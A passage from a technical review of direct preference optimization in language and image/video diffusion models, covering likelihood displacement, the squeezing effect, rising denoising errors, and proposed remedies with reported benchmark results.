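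Without the third token, A would gain whatever probability B lost. The result also depends on how similar A and B are. If B's vector were (−1, 0), the same calculation would raise A's logit by 2, lower B's by 2 and leave C's unchanged, so A would become more probable.

Longer answers have a hidden vector at every position. Razin and colleagues derive a measure for them, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let S₊ be the sum of the hidden vectors along the preferred answer and S₋ the sum along the dispreferred one. Then

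CHES = S₊·S₋ − ‖S₊‖²

A higher CHES score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. To test this, the researchers sorted two preference datasets by score and trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On the UltraFeedback dataset, groups with higher scores always had larger falls, and preferred answers in the lowest-scoring groups became more probable. The edit distance between the two answers, a measure proposed in earlier work, predicted almost nothing. Length explains part of the CHES score, though. Nearly all inner products between hidden vectors are positive, so a pair tends to score high if its dispreferred answer is longer than its preferred one.

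Displacement can weaken the behavior that developers are training. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own answers. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so they were similar in meaning, like "No" and "Never". Training lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

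Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, got a different result when they trained on a single pair. One training step made the preferred answer more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, and left unrelated answers almost unchanged. When the step used the whole dataset instead, many preferred answers became less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to answers being related in meaning, so that an update for one also changes others. Their single-pair result is consistent with the single-prompt experiments because, under the theory behind CHES, a preferred answer can become more or less likely depending on how similar it is to the dispreferred one. Kim and colleagues also took only one step, whereas Razin and colleagues reported the lowest point of a whole training run.

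### The squeezing effect

Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland identified another way a preferred answer can lose probability, called the squeezing effect. It arises when training pushes down an output that is already improbable. If the logits can move freely, a step of size η that lowers the log-probability of output j reduces its logit by η(1 − p_j) and raises the logit of every other output i by ηp_i. The logit of the most probable output therefore rises the most.

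Suppose four outputs have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one with a step of size 1. The new probabilities are 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The last output could lose at most 0.01, so most of the probability gained by the first output comes from the middle two. Pushing down the first output with the same step would raise all the others.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, restate Ren and Sutherland's result for a simple classifier with fixed inputs. A step against one class always lowers that class's probability and raises that of the most probable other class. Luo and colleagues attribute this to curvature, because the gap between the predicted probabilities and the target grows fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

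DPO also pushes the preferred answer up, which affects all other outputs in the opposite way to pushing the rejected answer down. The two effects cancel exactly when both answers are single tokens following the same prompt and each logit can change independently. In longer answers, the effects generally don't cancel because they act after different preceding words. Squeezing can therefore occur even when the answers aren't similar, but similarity can add to the damage.

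In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured how DPO on human preferences between chatbot replies changed the response probabilities of Pythia-410M, a small language model. The log-probability of preferred responses fell by 11.90 on average, a drop in probability by a factor of about 150,000, and that of dispreferred responses fell by 26.35. The margin therefore grew by 14.45, which would look like success to a developer who tracked only the margin. Unrelated responses fell by 27.55, while the model's most probable response gained 5.85.

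The size of the effect varies widely. On the same data, preferred responses fell by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, which has about as many parameters. On UltraFeedback, they rose by 1.13 in LLaMA-7B. Displacement is common under DPO but not inevitable, and model size alone doesn't predict it.

Once a preferred response's probability starts to fall, it may not recover. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four passes (epochs) through a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. Of the preferred summaries whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63% became less likely in each of the next three. This figure comes from one model and one dataset, but it suggests that extra training makes displacement worse.

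### Rising errors in diffusion models

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, tracked the denoising errors on preferred and dispreferred images while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. The margin widened as intended, but both errors rose. Over 2,000 training steps, sample images developed oversaturated colors and texture artifacts. In longer runs, reward models' scores for new images improved at first, then leveled off or declined.

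They explain the rising preferred error with a short calculation. Let L_w and L_l be the errors on the preferred and dispreferred images, and g_w and g_l their gradients with respect to the model's parameters. Diffusion-DPO reduces L_w and increases L_l. To control how strongly it does the latter, give the dispreferred gradient a weight λ, which is 1 in ordinary training. With learning rate η, the parameters change by

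Δθ = −η(g_w − λg_l)

For a small step, the change in the preferred error is the inner product of g_w with this update:

ΔL_w ≈ −η(‖g_w‖² − λ g_w·g_l)

If g_w·g_l is zero or negative, pushing the dispreferred error up can't raise the preferred one. If it is positive, the preferred error stays level or falls only when

λ ≤ ‖g_w‖² / (g_w·g_l)

For example, if the denoising errors on the preferred and dispreferred images have gradients g_w = (0.3, 0.1) and g_l = (0.6, 0.2), then ‖g_w‖² = 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 and g_w·g_l = 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20. The weight λ on the dispreferred gradient can therefore be at most 0.5 before the preferred error rises. With the usual weight of 1, the preferred error changes by ΔL_w = −η(0.10 − 0.20) = +0.10η. The dispreferred error rises by 0.20η, so the margin improves while the model gets worse at denoising both images.

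In this example g_l is twice g_w, so a weight of 0.5 cancels the update. A smaller weight would reduce both errors, but it would reduce the dispreferred image's error more, which would narrow the margin. When the gradients point in the same direction and the dispreferred image's gradient is longer, no weight can both keep the preferred image's error from rising and widen the margin.

The condition has the same form as the CHES score. A CHES score above zero means that S₊·S₋ is larger than ‖S₊‖², and a safe weight below 1 means that g_w·g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖². CHES uses a language model's hidden vectors, while the bound uses gradients. But in both kinds of model, the preferred sample becomes less likely when training against a similar dispreferred sample lowers the preferred sample's likelihood more than training toward the preferred sample raises it.

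Liu, Kong and colleagues (July 2026) independently reach the same inequality in *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors*, a text-to-video study. Their preferred sample is a real video, and their dispreferred sample is the model's reconstruction of that video after noise is added. The two videos are nearly alike, so their gradients point in similar directions. Each gradient's length grows with the denoising error, and Liu, Kong and colleagues argue that a trained model already fits the preferred video better. The dispreferred gradient is then longer and outweighs the preferred one, so the model comes to fit the preferred video worse. Late in their training runs, the error on preferred videos rose well above the reference model's. They interpret this as a fall in probability, although they measured denoising error. Xu, Kai and colleagues (2025) also study displacement in video diffusion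 models in *Beyond Reward Margin* and consider it a critical limitation of DPO.

Researchers disagree about whether such similar pairs are harmful. *Di3PO* (2026) recommends pairs of images that are identical except in one region, such as the lettering. Both images receive the same noise, so their noisy copies are identical in the shared background. According to *Di3PO*, the gradients from the background then nearly cancel, and training concentrates on the region that differs. *DenseDPO* (2025) reports a measurement that counts against this cancellation. It compares clean images with partly corrupted copies under the same noise, and the model's error was larger on the corrupted copy even in the regions where the two images were identical.

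A likely reason is that a denoising network uses the whole image to predict each part, so damage in one corner affects predictions elsewhere. The background gradients then don't cancel, and DPO raises the error in undamaged regions. Di3PO's argument may still hold for small, clean differences that barely affect the rest of the image.

### Where the lost probability goes

A softmax divides a total probability of one among the tokens in a fixed vocabulary, so when one continuation loses probability, others gain it. Researchers can observe this shift directly and read the resulting texts. In the single-prompt experiments, "Yes" gains when "No" falls, and in the Pythia measurements, the model's most likely response gains while the other groups of responses lose.

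The probabilities of all images under a diffusion model also add up to one, so if a preferred image becomes less probable, other images must become more probable. But Diffusion-DPO works with squared error rather than that total. It raises the error on the dispreferred image, and a prediction can move away from its target in any direction. The prediction consists of thousands of numbers, so most directions probably lead to leftover noise, false textures or wrong colors rather than another believable picture.

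Language and diffusion models also differ in how large the gradient can get. When training lowers the log-probability of a token in a language model, the gradient with respect to the logits has a norm of at most √2. In a diffusion model, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the prediction is twice the error, so it grows as the prediction gets worse. DPO counters this by giving less weight to well-separated pairs, but that weight depends on the margin between the two images, not on whether the model still denoises the preferred one well.

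The closest thing to a direct test is an artificial example. In *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small diffusion model to generate points on a circle in 32-dimensional space. They then applied Diffusion-DPO with pairs in which the point on the right half of the circle was always preferred. The generated points moved toward the right half, but many of them left the circle. Every valid point lies on the circle, so the model didn't simply exchange one kind of good sample for another.

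In real image models, Fu and colleagues measured rising errors on training pairs and observed worse samples in the same runs. They did not calculate the probability of any image, so we can only infer that the lost probability went to these degraded images. The network may instead have become worse at denoising everything. Measuring its error on unrelated images, as Mouiche and Bahi did with unrelated responses, would help show whether the damage is general.

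The contrast with language models also has limits, since preference training can make them degenerate too. A softmax guarantees that every token comes from the vocabulary, but not that the sentence makes sense. There is better evidence for a difference in what developers can observe. Displacement in text can produce a fluent answer with the opposite meaning, which a casual reader might miss, while in images it seems to appear as visible damage.

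### Remedies and their results

One approach is to remove the pairs that cause the problem. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of their refusal data with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and refusal rates rose instead of falling. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates more. However, filtering discards most of the data. It still worked when they kept 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more.

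Mouiche and Bahi instead weaken the push against a dispreferred response once it has become improbable. They multiply its log-ratio by a gate between 0 and 1, which in one version depends on the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The gate is about 0.99 when that mean is 0.20 and about 0.02 when it is 0.02. They compared this with several existing methods on Pythia-410M. DPO-Shift reduces the dispreferred term equally for all pairs, IPO targets a finite margin, and Cal-DPO ties the implicit rewards to fixed targets. Ren and Sutherland's remedy adds supervised fine-tuning before DPO.

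| Method | Change in margin | Change in preferred responses | Change in unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| More supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| DPO with the gate | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

The methods with the largest margins lowered the probability of preferred and unrelated responses the most. With the gate, DPO kept more than half of its margin, and the probability of preferred responses rose slightly instead of falling. Cal-DPO did almost as well without the gate. Better probabilities also led to better answers, though the evidence is thin. AI judges preferred the gated versions in 52.0% to 68.7% of comparisons, on only 30 prompts.

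Luo and colleagues address the curvature directly with logits-SAM, a method that slightly shifts the output layer's weights before computing each gradient. This dampens movement in sharply curved directions. In tests of this kind of training on GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, preferred responses became more probable, and the probability of the most probable response stopped rising.

Pipano and colleagues change the penalty from which DPO is derived. They prove that the DPO loss would be the same if the penalty for leaving the reference model covered only the answers in the dataset. With the KL penalty, an answer's contribution to the penalty is lowest when its probability is 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference value. If some answer outside the dataset is at least as good, the best solution to this restricted problem lowers the probability of every answer in the dataset, including the preferred ones,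 to 37% or less of its reference value. Their loss, SquaredPO, uses a penalty that is lowest at the reference probability. In practice it divides β by the ratio of the answer's current probability to its reference probability, so an answer that has lost half its probability gets twice the usual β.

With SquaredPO, 4.21% of the preferred summaries whose likelihood fell in the first epoch kept becoming less likely, compared with 99.63% under DPO. After four epochs, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the original model's in 34.7% of cases, and the SquaredPO model's in 51.0%. SquaredPO thus prevented the decline but hardly improved on the original model. DPO scored 51.8% after one epoch, so stopping it early would have worked about as well here.

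For diffusion models, Fu and colleagues turn their bound into a training method. Computing it exactly requires the full parameter gradients, which made a training step about 72% slower. They therefore use gradients with respect to the network's output, which are already available, and multiply the result by a safety factor. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 this factor was 0.1, so the weight of 0.5 in the example would become 0.05. The shortcut gives up the strict guarantee, but image scores were almost the same as with the full gradients. They also tested DPO-Positive, a remedy from language models that penalizes any loss of probability on the preferred sample, and MaPO, which drops the reference model:

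| Training of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PickScore | HPS | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2088 | 0.2697 | −0.0469 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.2168 | 0.2838 | 0.6619 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.2743 | 0.1705 |
| MaPO | 0.2124 | 0.2760 | 0.3308 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.2144 | 0.2780 | 0.3735 |
| Diffusion-DPO with the safeguard | 0.2174 | 0.2827 | 0.6211 |

The safeguard clearly improves Diffusion-DPO and reverses the rise in the preferred error. But supervised fine-tuning on the preferred images alone beats Diffusion-DPO with the safeguard on two of the three scores. With a safety factor of 0.1, the dispreferred image often has little influence, so much of the benefit may come from making DPO more like supervised fine-tuning. On the larger model SDXL, Diffusion-DPO with the safeguard did better, raising PickScore from 0.2290 to 0.2308, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 0.2228.

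Wang, Wang and colleagues later retested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found a smaller gain. On the same set of prompts, the safeguard raised ImageReward from 0.34 to 0.39, while supervised fine-tuning reached 0.52. But on two other sets of prompts, the safeguard achieved a higher ImageReward than supervised fine-tuning.

Liu, Kong and colleagues adapt the idea of DPO-Positive to video, adding a penalty that applies only when the model's error on the preferred video exceeds the reference model's. With this penalty, the model's error stayed near or below the reference model's throughout training. Their complete method also produced more realistic videos than ordinary DPO, but it builds pairs and selects frames differently, so the improvement can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

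Wang, Wang and colleagues' remedy gives more weight in the loss to errors in directions where the reference model's prediction is sensitive to small changes in the noisy image, because they expect these directions to lead away from realistic images. With this change, the generated points in the circle example stayed on the circle. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method scored 0.69 on ImageReward, compared with 0.34 for Diffusion-DPO. In a human evaluation on SDXL, people preferred its images for realism in 78% of comparisons. The explanation is less convincing than the results, because the heavier weight also applies to the dispreferred image. The loss rewards a larger error on that image, so the weighting should also strengthen the push in the directions that the method is meant to protect.

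## How far training moves a model, and what changes in it

Most remedies for likelihood displacement limit how far training moves a model. Several groups that work on image generators complain instead that Diffusion-DPO hardly moves the model at all. To judge this complaint, we have to separate three things that a benchmark score combines: how far the trained model is from its reference, where in the generating process it differs, and which features of its output have changed. A large move can change only the colors of a model's pictures, while a small one can make the model follow prompts it used to ignore.

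### Distance from the reference model

Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, compared pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 before and after Diffusion-DPO and saw "only subtle changes". They blame the frozen reference model, which in their view keeps training from exploring. The observation rests on sample images, although a proper distance is easy to define. If two models sample with the same amount of fresh noise at each step, the KL divergence between their denoising paths is a weighted sum of squared differences between their predictions:

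KL = Σ_t w(t) E ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_ref(x_t, t, c)‖²

The noisy images x_t come from the trained model's own sampling. The sum is never smaller than the KL divergence between the distributions of finished images, so a small sum would show that this divergence is also small.

Kang and colleagues monitor something easier to compute, the difference between two models' denoising errors on preferred training images. This compares how well the models fit the data, not how far apart their predictions are. If the true noise at some position is 0 and the models predict 0.3 and −0.3, both have a squared error of 0.09, so the monitored difference is zero even though the predictions differ by 0.6. The estimate can also be negative, unlike a KL divergence, so they take its absolute value.

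Their remedy is to copy the trained model into the reference every 32, 64 or 128 updates. Each copy resets the preference margin to zero. Frequent copying without a limit ruined the model, probably because a reference that can no longer make plausible pictures has nothing to hold the model to. They therefore stop copying once the reference's monitored difference from the original model passes 0.005. The table gives the share of prompts on which each version beat the original model, averaged over five automatic scorers:

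| Training of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 69.4% |
| β lowered from 5,000 to 1,000 | 69.5% |
| Learning rate raised from 10^(−8) to 5 × 10^(−8) | 24.4% |
| Reference reset to the original model when it drifts too far | 69.6% |
| Reference updated up to the limit | 76.8% |
| The same, with more training at high noise levels | 78.8% |

In the second row, cutting β fivefold made almost no difference, even though β is supposed to set how tightly training holds the model to its reference. Something else must be keeping the model close, and step size is an obvious candidate. AdamW, the optimizer in these runs, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so each update moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. At a learning rate of about 2 × 10^(−8), a thousand updates can shift a weight by only about 0.00002. But the runs with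 an updated reference had the same limit and did much better, so small steps can't be the whole explanation.

A newer reference doesn't always help. *SePPO* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) uses earlier versions of the model both as the reference and as the source of the dispreferred images. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ImageReward was 0.56 with the original model in both roles, 0.54 with the latest saved version and 0.62 with a randomly chosen earlier one. The differences are small, and they may not come from the reference alone, because the dispreferred images changed with it.

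One measurement for language models is the large fall in the log-probability of unrelated responses that Mouiche and Bahi found in Pythia-410M. There is no comparable figure for image models, because Kang and colleagues' threshold is a difference in squared error, which can't be converted to log-probability without the noise-level weights.

### Whether the updates fade too soon

Li and colleagues, who proposed Linear-DPO, blame the sigmoid in the loss. Let Δ be the bracket of four denoising errors in the Diffusion-DPO loss, which is negative when the model ranks a pair correctly, and let β̄ be the effective coefficient βTλ(t). The gradient for one pair is the gradient of the preferred image's error minus that of the dispreferred image's error, multiplied by

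ω = β̄ σ(β̄Δ)

The sigmoid starts at 0.5. With β̄ at 2,500, it drops below 0.05 once Δ reaches −0.0012, so a difference of about a thousandth in squared error removes most of a pair's influence. Li and colleagues call the resulting early standstill "pseudo-convergence".

Linear-DPO removes the factor β̄ in front of the sigmoid and replaces the sigmoid with a straight line, 0.2β̄Δ + 0.5, clipped to between 0.01 and 1. The reference becomes a moving average that gives the trained model a weight of 0.5% at each update. Li and colleagues also lower β̄ to 250 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 500 for the larger models. They train at a learning rate of 5 × 10^(−6), hundreds of times higher than the rates they criticize.

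On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Linear-DPO reaches an ImageReward score of 0.81, against 0.31 for Diffusion-DPO. The gap is smaller on SDXL, at 1.10 against 0.95, and the HPSv3 scores there are nearly identical (7.162 and 7.157). On the flow-matching model Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Linear-DPO's picture gets a higher HPSv3 score than Diffusion-DPO's for 64.3% of 2,532 prompts. The win rate on CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches its text, is close to even at 50.2%.

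The explanation is less convincing than the scores, because the straight line doesn't stay above the sigmoid. At β̄Δ = −1 the sigmoid gives 0.27 and the line 0.30, but at −2 the sigmoid gives 0.12 and the line 0.10, and at −3 they give 0.05 and 0.01. Moderately well-separated pairs therefore get less weight under the linear rule. The lower β̄ and the moving reference seem more likely to keep the updates going. With the lower β̄, a pair on Stable Diffusion 1.5 needs a tenfold larger error difference before its weight fades. The moving reference compares the model with an average of its own versions from roughly the last 200 updates. Li and colleagues tested the linear shape separately, and it gave the best PickScore of four shapes, so it may contribute something.

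Saturation also implies that a model trained with Diffusion-DPO ranks most of its training pairs correctly, and some of that ability should carry over to new pairs. Kang and colleagues tested 5,000 new pairs. The publicly released Diffusion-DPO model gave the preferred image the higher implicit reward in 48.3% of them, slightly below chance, compared with 60.1% for their own version. Rankings from noisy copies of the images are unreliable even for a good model, but 48.3% still suggests that the released model hadn't finished separating its training pairs.

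A third difficulty comes from a method that fades at least as quickly and still works. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, a different group from the one behind Linear-DPO, keep the same margin u but change the loss (their method is called DMPO). The resulting weight on a pair is

σ(u) σ(−u) (u* − u), with u* = log((1 − α)/α)

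With DMPO's setting of α = 0.01, u* is about 4.6, and the push stops entirely when the margin reaches that value. At a margin of 3, DMPO's weight is about 6% of its starting value, while DPO's is still about 9%. Yet DMPO raised ImageReward on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from −0.15 to 0.54, while the released Diffusion-DPO model scored 0.08. DMPO used β between 2,000 and 6,000 on the two older Stable Diffusion models and a learning rate of 10^(−5), so a large β doesn't by itself require a tiny learning rate. The DMPO paper attributes the method's advantage to the direction of the KL divergence, which has more to do with diversity than with saturation.

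Even the collapse at higher learning rates is in doubt. Kang and colleagues saw it at 5 × 10^(−8), but Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToPO*, ran Diffusion-DPO at 10^(−5) and report ordinary scores. They clip large gradients and raise the learning rate gradually, which may partly explain the difference.

A cleaner test would change only the shape of the weight, keeping the learning rate, β̄ and the reference fixed, and record the average weight throughout training. If the weights under plain Diffusion-DPO stayed near one half until the end, the saturation explanation would be wrong. So far, there is fairly good evidence that Diffusion-DPO stops short, but only weak evidence that the sigmoid is the cause.

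### What the dispreferred image adds

If the dispreferred sample is useful, DPO should beat supervised fine-tuning on preferred images alone. Zhang and colleagues report the opposite for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with an ImageReward of 0.68 for supervised fine-tuning, 0.30 for Diffusion-DPO and 0.08 for the original model. The DMPO paper reports 0.58, 0.76 and 0.51 for SDXL, so the order reverses. These two sets of figures come from different prompts, the first from the HPSv2 benchmark and the second from Pick-a-Pic. But the reversal survives when all the prompts come from Pick-a-Pic:

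| Model | Measured in tests of | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SePPO | −0.16 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DMPO | −0.15 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Linear-DPO | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ToPO | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| SDXL | DMPO | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| SDXL | Linear-DPO | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
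| SDXL | ToPO | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

Several groups sampled from the same released Diffusion-DPO models, so these seven experiments aren't all independent. The supervised baseline also varies. Kang and colleagues note that earlier studies fine-tuned it on both the winning and the losing images.

The most likely explanation is the quality of the training images relative to the model. The images in Pick-a-Pic come from an early version of SDXL and from Dreamlike, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Suppose the preferred image in a pair rates 5 out of 10 and the other rates 4. Copying the preferred image would improve a model whose own images rate 3 but worsen one whose images rate 7. Both models can still learn what makes an image better by comparing the two.

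In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, most of the gain on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the weaker model, didn't require knowing which image people had preferred. Training one version of their method on images drawn at random from the pairs, losers included, raised the model's ImageReward score from −0.16 to 0.52, level with supervised fine-tuning on the winners. Training their method on the winners alone raised the score to 0.62.

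Li and colleagues tested the idea more directly on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, using three datasets of increasing quality. The original model's HPSv3 score was 12.18.

| Training data | Supervised fine-tuning | Diffusion-DPO | Linear-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 11.35 | 11.59 | 11.84 |
| HPDv3, with images from many generators and photographs | 11.76 | 12.31 | 12.46 |
| HPDv3, only strong generators and photographs | 11.99 | 13.27 | 13.62 |

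Better images helped every method, as the explanation predicts. But training on Pick-a-Pic made the model worse with all three methods, so DPO's use of comparisons didn't prevent harm from poor data. Supervised fine-tuning also stayed below 12.18 even on the best dataset, which includes images from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium itself and from stronger models. Relative quality therefore explains much of the pattern, but not all of it. The same paper gives 12.84 instead of 13.27 for what appears to be the same Diffusion-DPO run, though both scores are above the original model's. The results also depend on the scorer. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, supervised fine-tuning raised this model's ImageReward from 0.96 to 1.09, more than Diffusion-DPO did.

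How far training moves the model explains another part of the difference. Linear-DPO uses the dispreferred images and trains at about the learning rate of supervised fine-tuning, and it beats supervised fine-tuning on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by 0.81 to 0.63. Diffusion-DPO may do poorly on that model more because it moves the model so little than because dispreferred images have little value.

In language models, the usual comparison has a different starting point. For their dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred replies, then applied DPO. This improved on the fine-tuned model, so DPO added to imitation here instead of competing with it. DPO was also the only computationally efficient method they tested whose replies GPT-4 judged better than the dataset's preferred replies.

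In *ToPO*, Xu and colleagues ran something close to an image version of this experiment. They started from a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model already fine-tuned on preferred images, which had an ImageReward of 0.64. A control version, essentially Diffusion-DPO with a small extra term, raised this to 0.77, which would match the language result. But they also report 0.25 for plain Diffusion-DPO, supposedly from the same starting point, which would mean it undid most of the gain from fine-tuning. The extra term can't explain the gap, since removing it from their full method lowered the score by only 0.005. The comparison is poor evidence either way until someone repeats it.

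### Noise levels and image regions

A preference may depend on one region of a picture, such as a legible number on a robot's chest, as well as on certain noise levels. ToPO tries to find the relevant regions without asking people to mark them. It adds the same noise to both images of a pair, at four noise levels, and has the frozen reference model denoise them. Where the squared errors differ, the model is responding differently to the two images, and ToPO gives those regions more weight in training. It then uses the network's attention maps, which link words of the prompt to parts of the picture, to favor differences that the prompt mentions.

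Across 1,716 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, the weights clearly varied by image region and noise level. The weights show where the model distinguishes the two images, which may not be where the reason for the preference lies. In a test with known target words, words for color, shape and texture got 26% to 40% more weight than comparable words, but words for counts and spatial relations did not get more.

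Xu and colleagues also trained with the weights flattened or randomly reassigned:

| Weights in ToPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As computed | 21.54 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Uniform | 21.24 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Shuffled | 21.38 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

The computed weights did best on all three measures, so their placement probably matters. But the shuffled weights beat the uniform ones on two of the three, which is odd if the benefit comes from training in the right places. Each result comes from a single run. The weights were also computed from a model without preference training, so they don't show where the tuned model ended up different.

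Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, come closer to that by following a video model, CogVideoX-2B, during training. They tracked the probability density of single denoising steps for preferred and dispreferred videos, with noise levels numbered from 0 to 1,000:

- Between 0 and 100, the densities fluctuated and often fell for both videos.
- Between 500 and 600, they were stable, and the preferred video's density was consistently higher.
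- Between 900 and 1,000, both rose but stayed close together.

Low step numbers usually mean a nearly clean video, though Yang and colleagues also describe the unstable early steps as close to pure noise. The usual reading makes sense, because at low noise each step's Gaussian is very narrow, so a slight error changes its density enormously.

They then gave each step an importance weight, the model's density for the step divided by that of the forward noising process, and clipped it to a range around 1. Steps where the two processes disagree count for less. The gains on VBench, a video benchmark, were small: Diffusion-DPO scored 81.16, their simpler version, which only clips and masks, scored 81.37, and the full method scored 81.53. Human raters separated the methods more clearly, ranking the full method first for 67% of 200 prompts and the simpler one for 29%.

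Kang and colleagues instead found that implicit rewards are smallest at high noise, where the layout forms, and concluded that training neglects those levels. Sampling them more often lowered the average win rate from 69.4% to 67.8% under a fixed reference. With an updated reference, it made almost no difference, but also weighting those levels more heavily added about two points. High noise levels may therefore carry a real preference that the loss measures on too small a scale, or they may carry little preference. Both possibilities remain open because one study used images and the other video.

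### What changes in the pictures

On SDXL, Diffusion-DPO improves the match between picture and prompt more than general attractiveness. In Li and colleagues' Linear-DPO tests, Diffusion-DPO raised the CLIP score from 0.365 to 0.374, while the predicted aesthetic rating went from 6.06 to 6.04. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, both scores rose.

GenEval gives a more concrete picture, because it uses an object detector to check images and doesn't depend on a model of human taste. Xu and colleagues measured the share of correct images for both models (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning):

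| Task | SD 1.5 | SD 1.5, SFT | SD 1.5, Diffusion-DPO | SDXL | SDXL, SFT | SDXL, Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Counting | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Color of one object | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Relative position | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Separate colors for two objects | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

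Supervised fine-tuning beats Diffusion-DPO on every task with the smaller model but loses on three of the five with SDXL, so the reversal is not just an artifact of ImageReward. Preference training also helps with only some parts of a prompt. After Diffusion-DPO, SDXL more often includes both requested objects, but it doesn't get better at putting one to the left of the other. Perhaps the people who chose between images in Pick-a-Pic seldom had to decide based on where objects were placed.

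### Changes inside the network

In a language model, DPO pushes the hidden vector along W₊ − W₋, which can displace a preferred one-word answer. The prompt affects the strength of this push but not its direction. If thousands of pairs contrast the same two kinds of answer, such as polite and rude ones, the pushes point in largely the same direction. The trained model then behaves much like the original with a fixed vector added to its hidden state, a technique known as steering.

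This is a good approximation only within limits. Longer answers involve a different contrast at every position. A general preference dataset also mixes many contrasts, which no single vector can handle, because a shift that makes one answer suitably cautious could make another uselessly vague.

In the best-known study of what changes inside a model, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small language model, less toxic. They first located vectors in the network that promote toxic words. Training left those vectors almost unchanged. Instead, the model learned a small shift in its internal activity that avoided triggering them, and Lee and colleagues could bring the toxic output back by amplifying what triggers the vectors. A very small change in the weights had greatly changed the model's behavior, so Diffusion-DPO's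 tiny steps don't prove that an image model learns little from it.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of a preference-tuned image generator. We don't know whether Diffusion-DPO removes a model's ability to draw distorted hands or only makes the model less likely to draw them.

Preference-guided diffusion, a method from February 2026, offers an indirect way to find out more. It keeps both the original and the tuned model and uses the difference between their predictions as guidance during generation. In its simplest form, with a strength s, such guidance is

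ε̂ = ε_ref + s(ε_θ − ε_ref)

At s = 0 this is the original model and at s = 1 the tuned one. A larger s goes further in the same direction. If the original predicts 0.40 for some position and the tuned model 0.42, a strength of 3 gives 0.46. An ideal network's noise prediction is −σ_t times the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy image, so the difference between the two predictions is

ε_θ − ε_ref = −(σ_t/β) ∇ [β log (p_θ(x_t|c) / p_ref(x_t|c))]

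The expression in square brackets is the implicit reward of the noisy image. Removing more of this predicted noise therefore moves the image toward a higher implicit reward. This resembles steering in a language model, except that the direction differs for every image, prompt and noise level.

The approach treats the difference between the trained and original models as a direction and moves further along it than training did. If pictures keep improving at strengths above 1, Diffusion-DPO found a useful direction and stopped early, as Kang and colleagues suspect. If colors oversaturate and textures break up instead, the difference also includes damage from raising denoising errors. To locate the effect of training without examining the network's internals, developers could also apply the guidance at only some noise levels and see which features of the picture change.

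## Reward overoptimization in text and in images

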